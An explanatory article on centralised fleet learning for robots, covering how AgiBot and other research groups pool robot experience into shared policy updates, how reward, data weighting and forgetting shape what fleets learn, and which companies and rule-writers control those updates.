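# Centralised control of learning updates across deployed robot fleets

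## What fleet learning is and who controls it

Fleet learning is a method of improving robots in which many machines run the same learned control program, send records of their work to a central computing system, and receive an updated program back. Companies use all or part of this method for driverless taxis, warehouse robots and humanoids. Whoever runs the central system can change every machine's behaviour at once, so it matters who decides on a change, what evidence they want first, and who else can stop or undo it.

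### One cycle, and the terms for its parts

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot that contains the whole loop. Sixteen two-armed robots worked on eight tasks. Four robots restocked grocery shelves and freezers. The other twelve brewed tea, made juice, mixed cocktails or packed shoes, with three robots on each job.

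When a tea robot fumbles the pitcher and runs out of time, its onboard computer uploads the complete record of the attempt, marked 0 for failure (a success earns 1). The record becomes available to the central trainer a median of 41 seconds later. The trainer mixes it with records from the other robots and older data, adjusts the control program, and publishes a new version after every 50 training steps. That version takes a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot, which loads it before its next attempt. All 16 robots load it, including those stocking freezers instead of making tea. Over four hours of this training, the average score across the eight tasks rose from 0.88 to 0.95, and the score for tea rose from 0.72 to 0.89.

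The *policy* is the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into actions. AgiBot's policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The 16 robots are a *fleet* because they run versions of the same policy and receive changes from one place. An *episode* is one attempt by one robot at one task, from start to success, failure or time limit. The *learner* is the central trainer, and an *update* is a new version of the policy that it sends to robots already in use. The people who stood by to take over when a robot got into trouble are *attendants*, and an *intervention* is the part of an episode that an attendant controls. The *operator* is the company that runs the fleet.

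Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) describes a fleet as robots that run one policy in separate places, such as different bins along an assembly line. It distinguishes fleets from swarms, whose robots coordinate on a common goal in a shared space. The robots in a fleet are connected through the learner and need never meet.

### Where the idea came from

In 2016, Google researchers had a group of robot arms practise grasping side by side and pooled all the attempts to train one neural network. Their 2018 system, QT-Opt, used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves from the outcomes of its own trials rather than only from human examples. Each arm collected grasp attempts at its own pace while a central process learned to estimate which movements would succeed. As Wang and colleagues point out, these earlier systems mostly learned short tasks from scratch, whereas AgiBot's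 robots began with a policy that could already do a fair amount.

Carmakers use the same loop. A car with cameras and a mobile connection can send back what it recorded on the road and receive new software over the same connection. According to Robohub, Elon Musk popularised the phrase "fleet learning" in 2016, in press releases about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and Toyota Research Institute and the driving-software company Wayve have used it since. The cars differed from Google's robot arms in who owned them, which matters a great deal for control. Google owned its arms and kept them in a laboratory, while Tesla's cars belonged to their drivers.

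### Where fleets run now

Robotaxis are the clearest large case. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a little over 700 cars in early 2023. By October 2026 it had about 4,000 and was planning for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its cars serve 15 metropolitan areas in the United States (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone they completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to state regulator data (reported in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

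The cars are spread unevenly across cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver. If the number of driving records is roughly proportional to the number of cars, the two Californian cities supply about half the records behind the software used in all the other cities.

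Warehouses hold far more robots, but most do simpler work. Amazon has over a million, and the great majority move shelves and goods. Only a few thousand are arms that pick up items or parcels, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on an Ars Technica interview with an Amazon vice-president. Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms during 2026. People still back up the arms. In early 2025, Vulcan, an arm that reaches into crowded shelf compartments, extracted the item in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts. About a fifth of requests went to a human worker because the system could not plan a pick.

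The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. The total is a poor measure of learning because the International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts any reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes, whether it is a welding arm that repeats one fixed path or an arm with a learned policy.

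Humanoids are the newest group, and estimates of their shipments differ widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide counts from research firms, 19,100 and "more than 22,000". The market analysts at IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). A Chinese industry committee claims more than 40,000 from China alone, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. For example, the federation's figure for 2025, about 7,000, covers only full-size machines for professional use, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of the federation's release.

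Many of those 7,000 robots were not doing productive work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that research institutions and companies that use the robots to generate training data had bought many of them (*Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). Carmakers were running pilots with a handful or a few dozen robots per plant. AgiBot says it had built 20,000 robots by September 2026 (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Gasgoo reports that more than 300 AgiBot robots are in a theme park, 100 are shopping guides in ASDA shops, and others are on a tablet inspection line at the electronics maker Longcheer. Shipments therefore give the size of a possible fleet, but the learning fleet is probably much smaller, because some robots, such as those performing at a theme park, may never send an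 episode to a learner.

### Three functions that give control

Control over a fleet comes from collecting the data, training the policy and deploying it. One company can do all three, or several can divide the work.

The company that collects the data decides what the robots record, which episodes reach the learner, and who watches the robots. These decisions affect what the policy learns. In AgiBot's experiment, the attendants judged for themselves when a robot needed help, and their interventions went into the training data alongside the robots' own attempts, so an attendant who stepped in early would teach the policy something different from one who waited.

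The trainer chooses what to reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else, a tidy pour and a messy one get the same reward as long as both count as success. The trainer also sets the balance between old and new data (about half and half during AgiBot's live training) and decides which parts of the network to update.

Deployment is the choice of which version runs on which robot, and when. In the procedure that Wang and colleagues published, every robot receives the latest policy after a set number of training steps, with no test in between. They list as a limitation that their method does not explicitly model safety. This is tolerable for 16 robots with people standing by, but a robotaxi company would want a *release gate*, a test or decision that a new version must pass before robots receive it.

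Holding one function gives a company less power than it might seem. A customer who can refuse an update but cannot train one has a veto and nothing more, since the only alternative is the old version with its old faults. A firm that owns the data but has no learner can withhold the data, which slows improvement and does nothing about the policy already running. And a firm that trains but cannot deploy has to persuade somebody. Only a company with all three functions can go from one robot's mistake to a changed fleet without asking another company. (Regulators are another matter.)

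### Three arrangements

In the *single-company arrangement*, one firm makes or adapts the robots, runs them and trains them. Waymo is the main example. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* describes how the company buys vehicles, including Zeekr vans, and fits them with computers and sensors. Waymo then operates the taxi service, provides remote staff who help cars in difficulty, and trains the driving software. In Austin and Atlanta the service runs through Uber's app, but the driving software is still Waymo's. Amazon's warehouse robots also fit this arrangement, since Amazon develops them for its own buildings. Customers do not own the machines in this arrangement, so they cannot refuse an update.

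Tesla is an example of the *sold-product arrangement*, in which a manufacturer keeps updating robots or cars that customers own. Tesla controls what the driving software does and can change it years after the sale, although the buyer decides where the car goes. Even a recall for a safety defect may be carried out by a software download. Owners have only the choices the manufacturer builds in, such as postponing an installation or declining to share data. Tesla also runs its own robotaxis, and for those cars it belongs in the same category as Waymo. A company that sells humanoid robots to shops and theme parks also fits the sold-product arrangement if it keeps sending them new policies.

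Rental makes these two harder to tell apart. LiveNews.co.nz reports that "robots as a service", where customers pay to use a robot instead of buying it, is already the dominant business model for transport and logistics robots in the United States. A rented robot works at the customer's site, but the supplier usually still owns it, and the customer controls updates only as far as the contract allows.

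In the *split arrangement*, the model supplier, the robot maker and the customer are different firms. AgiBot's experiment partly fit this description. Its policy began as π0.5, a vision-language-action model that the American company Physical Intelligence built on vision and language components from Google. AgiBot retrained its own copy, so Physical Intelligence had no part in what the robots learned afterwards. A supplier would have a part in later learning if it kept the model on its own servers or did the retraining itself.

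If such a robot worked on a line like Longcheer's and the supplier still ran its training, the factory would control what the cameras may film, the robot maker would control the channel that delivers updates, and only the supplier could change the model. Any of them could block a change, which may offer some protection. Each would hold only part of the record, though, and it is not obvious that any of them could trace a dropped tablet back to the training run that caused it.

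### Why a learned update is not a patch

An ordinary software patch replaces lines of code. A reviewer can compare the old and new versions, see that the change affects, for example, the routine that closes the doors, and focus the tests there. Patches sometimes cause unexpected problems elsewhere, and long ones are tedious to read, but engineers can see what changed and reason about it.

A learned update doesn't come with a list of the behaviours it changed. During live training, AgiBot's learner changed only the part of the policy that generates movements, which has about 300 million adjustable numbers. An engineer could list every number that changed, but the list wouldn't show which behaviours changed, because no single number stands for "grip the pitcher" and the numbers that guide pouring also guide opening a freezer door.

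The experiment includes a good illustration. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also retrained their starting policy with an older method, HG-DAgger, which learns by imitating human corrections and successful attempts. Shelf restocking rose from 0.70 to 1.00 and shoe packing from 0.70 to 0.90. Juice-making stayed at 0.66, and tea-making slipped from 0.64 to 0.60. The slip is small, and human raters scored these long tasks step by step, so it may be noise. Either way, nobody could have settled the matter by reading the update. Somebody had to have the robots make tea. (Trade-offs of this kind are not inevitable: AgiBot's own method beat the starting policy on all eight tasks.)

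Averages can also hide worse performance on some cases at a much larger scale. Amazon's Robin arm, which lifts parcels out of a pile, chooses its grasps with a model that Amazon trained on records of real picks. According to Huxiu, the arm succeeds 93.73% of the time, compared with 92.28% for the older strategy. That is a real gain over millions of parcels, but the arm could still have become worse at a particular kind of parcel, and only a breakdown by kind would show this.

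Many updates combine new code for one function with new network weights for another. A customer or regulator can review the code, but to find out how the robots will behave after the update, they have to run their own tests or rely on test results from the company that trained the network.

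## How robots' experience becomes one shared policy

AgiBot's live training took four hours, but most of the skill in the final policy came from data the company already had. Wang and colleagues started with 652.5 hours of recordings of the eight tasks. In 336.6 of those hours, people steered the robots through a task successfully. Earlier policies running without human help produced another 128 hours, nearly a third of which were failures. The remaining 187.9 hours are "play", in which people deliberately steered the robots into awkward situations to record examples of things going wrong.

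Training on these recordings had two stages. First the policy, a copy of π0.5, learned to imitate the successful demonstrations. Wang and colleagues saved a fixed copy of the result, the *reference policy*, as an anchor for all later training. Then they applied reinforcement learning to all the recordings, including failures. This is *offline* training, because no robot moves while it runs. *Online* training adds new episodes from robots at work.

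### From the robots to the learner and back

New episodes from all eight tasks go into one shared store, or *buffer*. A coordinating program gives each new state of the buffer a version number so all the machines in the learner train on the same data. In one eight-hour run, the 16 robots produced 1,604 episodes, and the system lost none of them during normal operation.

Interventions go into the same buffer and get the same final label as the rest of the episode. If an attendant reliably corrects a certain kind of fumble, the episodes containing it end in success, so training may give the fumble a higher value than it would deserve without the attendant.

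### From one label to better movements

The robot gets a reward of 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 at every moment before that, regardless of how neatly it worked. A tea episode lasts three to five minutes, with 30 movement commands a second, so the learner has only one number for judging several thousand commands. The policy produces these commands in blocks of 30, each about one second of movement, and the learner has to work out which blocks mattered.

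It does this with two extra networks. The first, the *critic*, estimates Q(s,a), which is how promising movement *a* is in situation *s*, where *s* covers the camera images, the joint positions and the instruction. The second network, V(s), estimates how the critic's values are distributed across the recorded movements for situations like *s*. Near the pitcher, for example, the records may include firm grasps that led to tea and sloppy ones that led to a spill.

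The learner trains the critic towards this target:

$$y = r_t + \gamma^{30}\,\mathrm{Quant}_\tau\big(V(s_{t+30})\big)$$

The value of a second of movement is the reward that arrives during that second plus the slightly discounted value of the situation it leads to. The value of that next situation is a quantile of the distribution, meaning the smallest value that equals or exceeds those of at least a share τ of the recorded movements. For example, if five recorded movements have values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their 0.6 quantile is 0.5 and their 0.9 quantile is 0.9. As the learner repeats this calculation, the reward of 1 at the end of successful episodes spreads backwards, second by second, to the early grasps that made success possible.

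A high quantile favours the better movements among those on record. An average would undervalue a good early grasp because the next step failed in other episodes. A maximum over all possible movements would include ones no robot has tried, for which the critic's estimate may be far too high. Wang and colleagues set τ from a base of 0.6 offline and 0.9 online, and lowered it where the distribution was widely spread, so the target is more cautious where the critic's estimates are less certain.

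The discount γ is 0.9999 per command, which compounds to about 0.49 over four minutes, so a certain success four minutes away is worth roughly half as much as an immediate one. Training therefore favours speed even though the reward doesn't include it. Average time on the long tasks fell by 23.75 seconds compared with the reference policy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fewer hesitations and retries.

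The last step turns values into behaviour. The learner moves the policy towards

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

Here π_ref(a|s) is the probability that the reference policy would choose movement *a*, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Each movement's old probability is multiplied by a bonus that grows with its value, and λ sets how strongly value counts. AgiBot used λ = 2. If the reference policy would choose two grasps equally often, and one has a value of 0.9 and the other 0.4, the formula shifts the odds from 50:50 to about 56:44. With λ = 0.1 they would be more than 99:1. AgiBot's setting therefore changes each choice only slightly, but a tea episode contains a couple of hundred such choices, and the changes add up.

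The formula also limits what the fleet can learn. It multiplies each movement's probability under the reference policy by a bonus based on the movement's value, so a movement that the reference policy would almost never make stays almost absent, however high its value. The people who chose the demonstrations therefore largely fixed the range of movements the fleet could later pick from.

This kind of policy generates a movement by starting from random noise and refining it over several small steps. Sending the critic's signal back through all of those steps is slow and unstable, so Wang and colleagues used Q-learning with Adjoint Matching, which converts the signal into a separate correction for each step.

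Not every network changes at every stage:

| Network | Offline training | Online training | Goes to the robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the policy that processes images and language | changes | frozen | yes |
| Part of the policy that generates movements | changes | changes | yes |
| Reference policy | fixed | fixed | no |
| Critic and value networks | change | change | no |

Freezing the image and language part reduces the compute needed for updates and preserves what that part learned from far more varied data. The last column matters for control because a customer who copied the policy off a robot would still lack the critic, which is the closest thing to a record of which movements were rated as good in training.

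### What four hours of live training achieved

Each online method trained for four hours on the fleet, which produced about 60 robot-hours of data. The four grocery tasks were nearly solved before live training began, so the four long tasks are more informative than the overall average of 0.95. On the long tasks, imitation of demonstrations alone scored 0.68, offline reinforcement learning 0.79, and the full method 0.91. HG-DAgger, an older imitation method, had about as much live data but scored only 0.73, so live data alone doesn't explain the gain.

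The learner's design also mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced the distribution and its quantile with a single estimated value and changed nothing else, the online score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78, slightly below what their own method achieved without live training.

The average of 0.95 mixes two kinds of score, so it is not the share of jobs done. A grocery episode either succeeds or fails. A long task has five to eight steps, and trained raters gave each step 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a minor flaw or a single retry, and 0 for a failure. A robot that failed one of eight steps every time might never serve a cup of tea, but it would score 0.875, the same as a robot that always finished but needed a retry at two of the eight steps. The 0.89 for tea is therefore not a completion rate.

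The system of robots, shared buffer and central learner predates the learning method. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SOP*, built it at AgiBot and tested it with ten robots that restocked groceries, folded laundry and assembled boxes. Their strongest argument for live data is a comparison on a policy that had seen only half of the usual pretraining data. Three hours of live training raised its success rate from 0.571 to 0.800, while another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised it from 0.576 to 0.612. The policy's own episodes contain many examples of its particular mistakes, which demonstrators can't anticipate.

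### Learning without corrections, on up to 96 robots

AgiBot's method still needs attendants who can take over a robot and do the job well. They are expensive, and a fleet ten times the size would need many more of them. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI tried to remove that need with an approach they call Collective Experience Learning, described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026). Attendants mark each episode as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watch for danger, but they don't correct the robots.

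A bare failure label gives no hint of what the robot should have done. The method looks for the answer in other robots' successes:

1. When an episode fails, the system takes up to three seconds of it, ending a third of a second before the recorded end.
2. It compares the camera images and joint positions in that clip with every successful episode in the buffer, allowing for differences in speed, and picks the ten closest matches.
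3. It extends each match by a second on either side, so that it includes the approach and the follow-through.
4. It raises the chance that the learner will train on those stretches, and the policy learns to imitate them. It never imitates the failed movements.

If a robot keeps toppling the lid of a phone box, the learner spends more time on episodes in which a lid went on properly. The weight of each recorded block of movement *i* follows a simple rule:

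$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + (\text{overlap with the matched stretches})$$

The learner then draws blocks in proportion to their weights. Repeated failures of one kind keep raising the weights of the relevant successes, while older increases fade. When 16 robots packed phones, the success rate was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% when the learner drew evenly from all successes.

The average success rate across five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. On phone packaging, which takes two to three minutes, it rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots. Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data, which leaves a margin of error of a few percentage points. The final policies beat the human teleoperators on all five tasks. The six teleoperators averaged 75% on phone packaging, ranging individually from 25% to 95%, so demonstration quality depends heavily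 on the operator.

"Without corrections" applies only to this last stage. The team had reached the 81.0% starting point using human demonstrations and then human interventions across several robots. Demonstrations alone had given 36.3%, so most of the improvement still came from experts.

The fleet-size results are less simple than the headline. Each figure below is the success rate, in percent, after training with that many robots:

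| Task | Start | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Stool assembly | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Phone packaging | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

Small fleets made the policy worse. Its score on phone packing fell from 79.2% to 50.8% with four robots and to 70.8% with eight. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet doesn't gather enough varied successes to match its failures. An operator can therefore make a policy worse by updating it on too little varied data, even when the same procedure works well with a larger fleet.

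The results also don't show that 96 robots are better than a few robots running for longer. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots produced about 24 times as much data as four, and nobody tested four robots for 24 times as long. In Pan and colleagues' results, using four robots instead of one saved time but took more data to reach a success rate of 0.8. One robot took 173.6 minutes (2.9 robot-hours), and four took 71.7 minutes (4.8 robot-hours).

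Two other limits matter for control: all 96 robots were at one site, and each task had its own policy. The experiment shows that many similar robots can learn one task from one another's experience. It doesn't test whether a single policy can work across different sites, which is what a commercial operator would need.

### What the operator decides on the way

The loop looks automatic, but at several points somebody has chosen what the policy will learn from.

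In Yu and colleagues' system, a robot uploads an episode only once it is complete and an attendant has labelled it. If the robot's control process crashes, the unfinished recording is lost. The largest run had 30 faults on 22 robots in under eight hours, so the loss of data is small, but it systematically removes the moments before a breakdown.

Some of the data that robots collect has little effect on the shared policy. During the earlier stage with human interventions, Yu and colleagues noticed that 5–10% of training samples fitted the policy very badly, and they filtered out the worst-fitting ones in each batch. They acknowledge that this biases the training and that a bad fit doesn't prove the human was wrong. The filter is a sensible defence against clumsy corrections, but an unusual workplace would also produce corrections that fit badly, so the filter could discard data from the site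 that most needed the policy to change.

A third choice is who or what does the labelling. Attendants did it in Collective Experience Learning. *USER* (Zang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source training system in which the reward can come from fixed rules, people or a learned model that judges the outcome. Pan and colleagues also name automatic success detection as a way to cut the human work. If a model did the labelling, the person on the shop floor who can see that the box is slightly crushed would no longer have a say, and whoever trained the model would set the standard for every site.

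Zang and colleagues' system stores each episode with a timestamp and the version of the policy that produced it, so an investigator could at least find out which version was running when a recording was made.

The update interval also affects performance, and shorter is not always better. In the phone-packaging tests with 16 robots, a new policy every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success, compared with 80.0% for every 1,500 steps and 75.0% for every 100. The 100-step interval may have done worst because each version had too little time for its faults to appear. AgiBot's 50-step interval belongs to a different method, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

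Then there is weighting. Pan and colleagues gave each of M tasks the same weight, 1/M, however much data it had. Within a task, they set the share of fresh data by how badly the policy was currently fitting it:

$$\omega_{\mathrm{new}} = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_{\mathrm{new}}}}{e^{\alpha \ell_{\mathrm{new}}} + e^{\ell_{\mathrm{old}}}}$$

The two ℓ terms are the recent average training errors on new and old data, and α, which is greater than 1, favours the new data. The result was kept between 0.2 and 0.8 so that both kinds of data continued to influence training.

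Equal weights are a deliberate choice. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, note that π0.5's default is to pool all the data and sample in proportion to dataset size, so the model trains more on larger datasets. AgiBot's offline recordings include 179.8 hours of juice-making and 26.9 hours of restocking an open cooler. Under the default, the model would train nearly seven times as much on juice-making as on restocking.

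### How a small site gets outvoted

The same arithmetic applies to places. If site *k* supplies *n_k* training samples, and the learner draws from the pool in proportion to size, it is minimising

$$L = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,L_k$$

where L_k is the error at site *k* and N is the total number of samples. Suppose a fleet has 100 robots, and two of them work in a shop where the freezer door opens from the other side. That shop has 2% of the weight.

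The result depends on whether the robot's cameras can see the hinge. If they can, the network can learn both doors, although it gets little practice on the rare one. If they can't, the two situations look identical and the policy has to treat them the same way. A policy trained by imitation will match the proportions in the data, so it pulls the right way for that shop about one time in 50. Reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem either, because the critic averages over outcomes it can't tell apart. It gives the movement that works in that shop a value of about 0.02 and the one that works everywhere else about 0.98.

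This would barely lower the fleet's average success rate. Suppose an update raises success from 90% to 95% on the other 98 robots, while the two in the shop fall from 90% to 10%. The average still rises from 90% to 93.3%, so the update is a clear improvement by the usual measure.

Driverless taxis have the same imbalance. If Waymo counted all driving records equally, a city with a few dozen of its roughly 4,000 cars would have about 1% of the weight.

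Equal weights per task don't solve this, because both freezers belong to the same task. Equal weights per site would help, but the learner would then train repeatedly on the small shop's few episodes and might memorise them. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal results. When Zhu and colleagues trained one policy on five one-armed tasks with equal weights, it scored 33.3 out of 100 on button-pressing, while a policy trained on that task alone scored 100. On towel-folding, the shared policy scored 92 and the single-task policy scored 52. Some tasks gained from sharing a network and one lost badly, and this could not be predicted from the weights.

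Collective Experience Learning uses every failure at a site to direct attention to the problem, but only successes supply movements to copy. During the 96-robot run, each robot completed between 45 and 222 episodes. Some succeeded in most of their episodes, while others, such as robots 6 and 7, failed in most. A robot that usually fails mostly identifies problems, and other robots supply the movements to solve them. This works well when all the robots work at the same kind of table. In the shop with the odd freezer, however, the closest matches would probably show the door opening the wrong way.

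This part of the argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, since Wang and colleagues report results by task, not by site, and Yu and colleagues had only one site. Still, the mechanism is simple enough that operators should have to show, site by site, that it isn't happening. A site could avoid it by training its own copy of the policy, but it would then lose the benefit of the pooled data, which can be large. When Yu and colleagues trained on human corrections from a single robot, success at stool assembly on other robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. They suspect that the policy had overfitted to one workstation and one person's habits.

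### Forgetting after updates

A small site loses out because it has little data. Skills learned from older data can also disappear, because training a network on something new can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

The clearest evidence of forgetting on real robots comes from Zhu and colleagues, who taught π0.5 five one-armed tasks in sequence: stacking bowls, hanging a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. Separate policies for each task averaged 86.9 out of 100 on a partial-credit scale, while the single policy that learned all five averaged 31.4 at the end. It scored 85 on pushing a box, the last task it learned, but 20 on stacking bowls and 0 on hanging a cup, the first two. Five two-armed tasks gave a similar result, with an average of 38.3 for the single policy and 88.0 for separate ones.

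Zhu and colleagues fixed this by keeping a fifth of the old episodes and using them for about one training batch in five, which raised the average to 97.2 in both sets. Keeping only 2% of the old episodes worked nearly as well. When they alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, practice with one arm weakened the two-armed skills, so they raised the share of old data to 30% and drew two-armed episodes twice as often.

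*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) is more optimistic. Zhu and colleagues reply that such tests mostly use simulated tasks that resemble one another, and that pretraining may have included some of those tasks. In that case, a good score shows that the model has recovered old knowledge rather than learned something new without forgetting the old. Their own tests on physical robots avoid both problems, so they are the better guide to how a working fleet would perform.

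The type of training also seems to matter. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models that learned tasks in sequence forgot little when trained by reinforcement learning and more when trained by imitation. A plausible explanation is that imitation pushes the policy towards the movements in the data, even ones it would be unlikely to make itself, while reinforcement learning works from movements the policy already makes and so tends to keep it closer to where it started. However, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found serious forgetting under reinforcement learning too, although it tested models that answer questions about images rather than models that control robots.

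AgiBot's live training has several protections against forgetting. Half of each batch is old data, the image and language part is frozen, and the reference policy keeps the movements near their starting point. Scores held up over four hours on the eight tasks, all of which were in the buffer. Wang and colleagues didn't test a skill that the original π0.5 had but the buffer lacked, and Pan and colleagues list learning new skills without forgetting as an open question for this kind of system.

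Forgetting may also explain part of the drop in the small fleets that packed phones. Yu and colleagues didn't carry the original demonstrations and corrections over into the new buffer, which keeps only a moving window of recent successes. With four robots, the policy was training on a narrow set of new episodes, with none of the data it had first learned the task from. A test that added some of the old data back would show whether forgetting contributed.

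If a shared policy needs old episodes to retain a skill, the company that stores those episodes also decides which skills the policy retains. An operator that deletes a departing customer's recordings, or old ones to save space, may weaken a skill that other customers still use, and the loss would appear only after a later update.

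## Who decides what counts as acceptable behaviour

AgiBot's critic learns which behaviour is good only from a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so what it learns depends heavily on what people count as a success. Companies also set standards for a fleet through attendants' corrections, written rules, and numerical thresholds such as a minimum following distance.

### Success, failure and the near miss

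Suppose a restocking robot swings a carton past a shopper's head, misses by a few centimetres, and puts the carton neatly on the shelf. Wang and colleagues count a grocery episode as successful if the robot follows the instruction and finishes within the time limit, as this one did. The near miss counts against the policy only if the person labelling the episode marks it as a failure. Otherwise the episode receives a reward of 1, and training may make the swing more likely. If the swing saves time, training slightly favours it, because with AgiBot's discount, finishing two seconds sooner makes a success worth about 0.6% more.

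A cautious robot can be scored as a failure. If it runs out of time while waiting for a customer to move, it gets the same 0 as a robot that smashes a jar. Whoever set the time limit decided how long a robot can wait, perhaps without thinking of it as a safety decision.

The company could tell labellers to fail every episode with a near miss, but then the neat placement would also get a 0. It could instead subtract a penalty for each near miss, but somebody would have to choose its size. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy scores higher by risking a near miss whenever avoiding it would lower the chance of success by more than ten percentage points.

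The company that trains the policy defines success, and attendants apply that definition. AgiBot published its definition in a research paper. A shop that rents a robot would see how the robot behaves but probably not the labels on its episodes. Only the company that holds the recordings can change those labels. If it decides in December that near misses are failures, it can relabel June's episodes and train on them again.

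Software can now do some of this judging. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the Google model, which plans a robot's tasks and follows them on video, detects failures such as spills and slips. Its estimates of partial progress are still rough. It correctly identifies which fifth of a task a video frame belongs to 57.4% of the time. Even a perfect spill detector would not flag the swinging carton unless its developer had counted near misses as failures.

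### Corrections from attendants

AgiBot's attendants decide when to step in, but the learning method determines how much their judgement counts. In AgiBot's own method, whether a correction counts as good depends on the outcome of the episode. RECAP, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison, treats every human correction as good regardless of what happens next. HG-DAgger trains the robot to imitate successful attempts as well as corrections, so an attendant who doesn't correct a sloppy pour in effect approves it if the tea still gets served.

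If one attendant stops the arm whenever a person comes within a metre and another waits until half a metre, the shared policy ends up with behaviour that neither of them chose. The attendants of sixteen robots could easily agree on a distance. For a thousand robots, the operator would need a manual, and whoever wrote it would set the standard.

Attendants influence what the robots learn by correcting them, but they have very little authority. They can see their own robots but not what the system learned from their corrections. The operator can retrain or replace attendants, or leave their corrections out of the training data, and attendants can do nothing about an update they disagree with.

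### Written rules and the ASIMOV benchmarks

Rules in ordinary language are the easiest criteria for an outsider to read. Google DeepMind calls a set of them a *robot constitution*. Its first was for AutoRT, a system in which a language model chose tasks for robots gathering training data. OODA Loop describes that constitution as "safety-focused prompts", inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, instructing the model to avoid tasks involving people or animals.

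People wrote those rules by hand. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models draft rules from data. A model uses real scenes and hospital injury reports to generate undesirable situations and rules that would prevent them. An "auto-amending" step then looks for cases that a rule handles badly and rewrites the rule with more nuance. The finished rules go into the instructions of the model that decides whether a proposed action is acceptable.

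The first ASIMOV benchmark was built to test whether a written constitution helps a robot's model judge what is acceptable. It contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, and compares models' verdicts with human judgements. The best constitution reached 84.3% agreement, the average of 87.7% in normal use and 80.9% under adversarial prompts. With no constitution, agreement in normal use was already 83.6%, so the written rules added about four points. Most of the agreement therefore came from the underlying model's training, which a customer can't edit.

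Sermanet and colleagues hold that no single constitution suits every setting and that humans have the final say. Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*, the Japanese version of a launch announcement, presents the framework as a way for people to create, modify and apply constitutions, but doesn't specify which people. In a centrally run fleet, they would be whoever can edit the model's instructions, and they could change the rules for every robot without retraining the model.

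*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces the second version of the benchmark, which is smaller and harder. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit. The written scenarios and videos are based on US hospital injury records. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model has to name the likely injury, its severity, and whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk. The images test rules about the robot's own body, such as a limit of 10 kg per arm and 20 kg in total.

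A clear rule is little use if the model fails to recognise that it applies. The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios, but the best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. Models did even worse on physical limits. When asked to point to objects they could safely handle, they broke the stated rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often over the shape and type of the gripper.

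Five people rated each written scenario and each video, and Jindal and colleagues dropped those with too much disagreement. That is sensible for a test that needs right answers, but it also removes many of the cases in which people dispute what is acceptable. A high score therefore means the model agrees with people where they mostly agree with one another.

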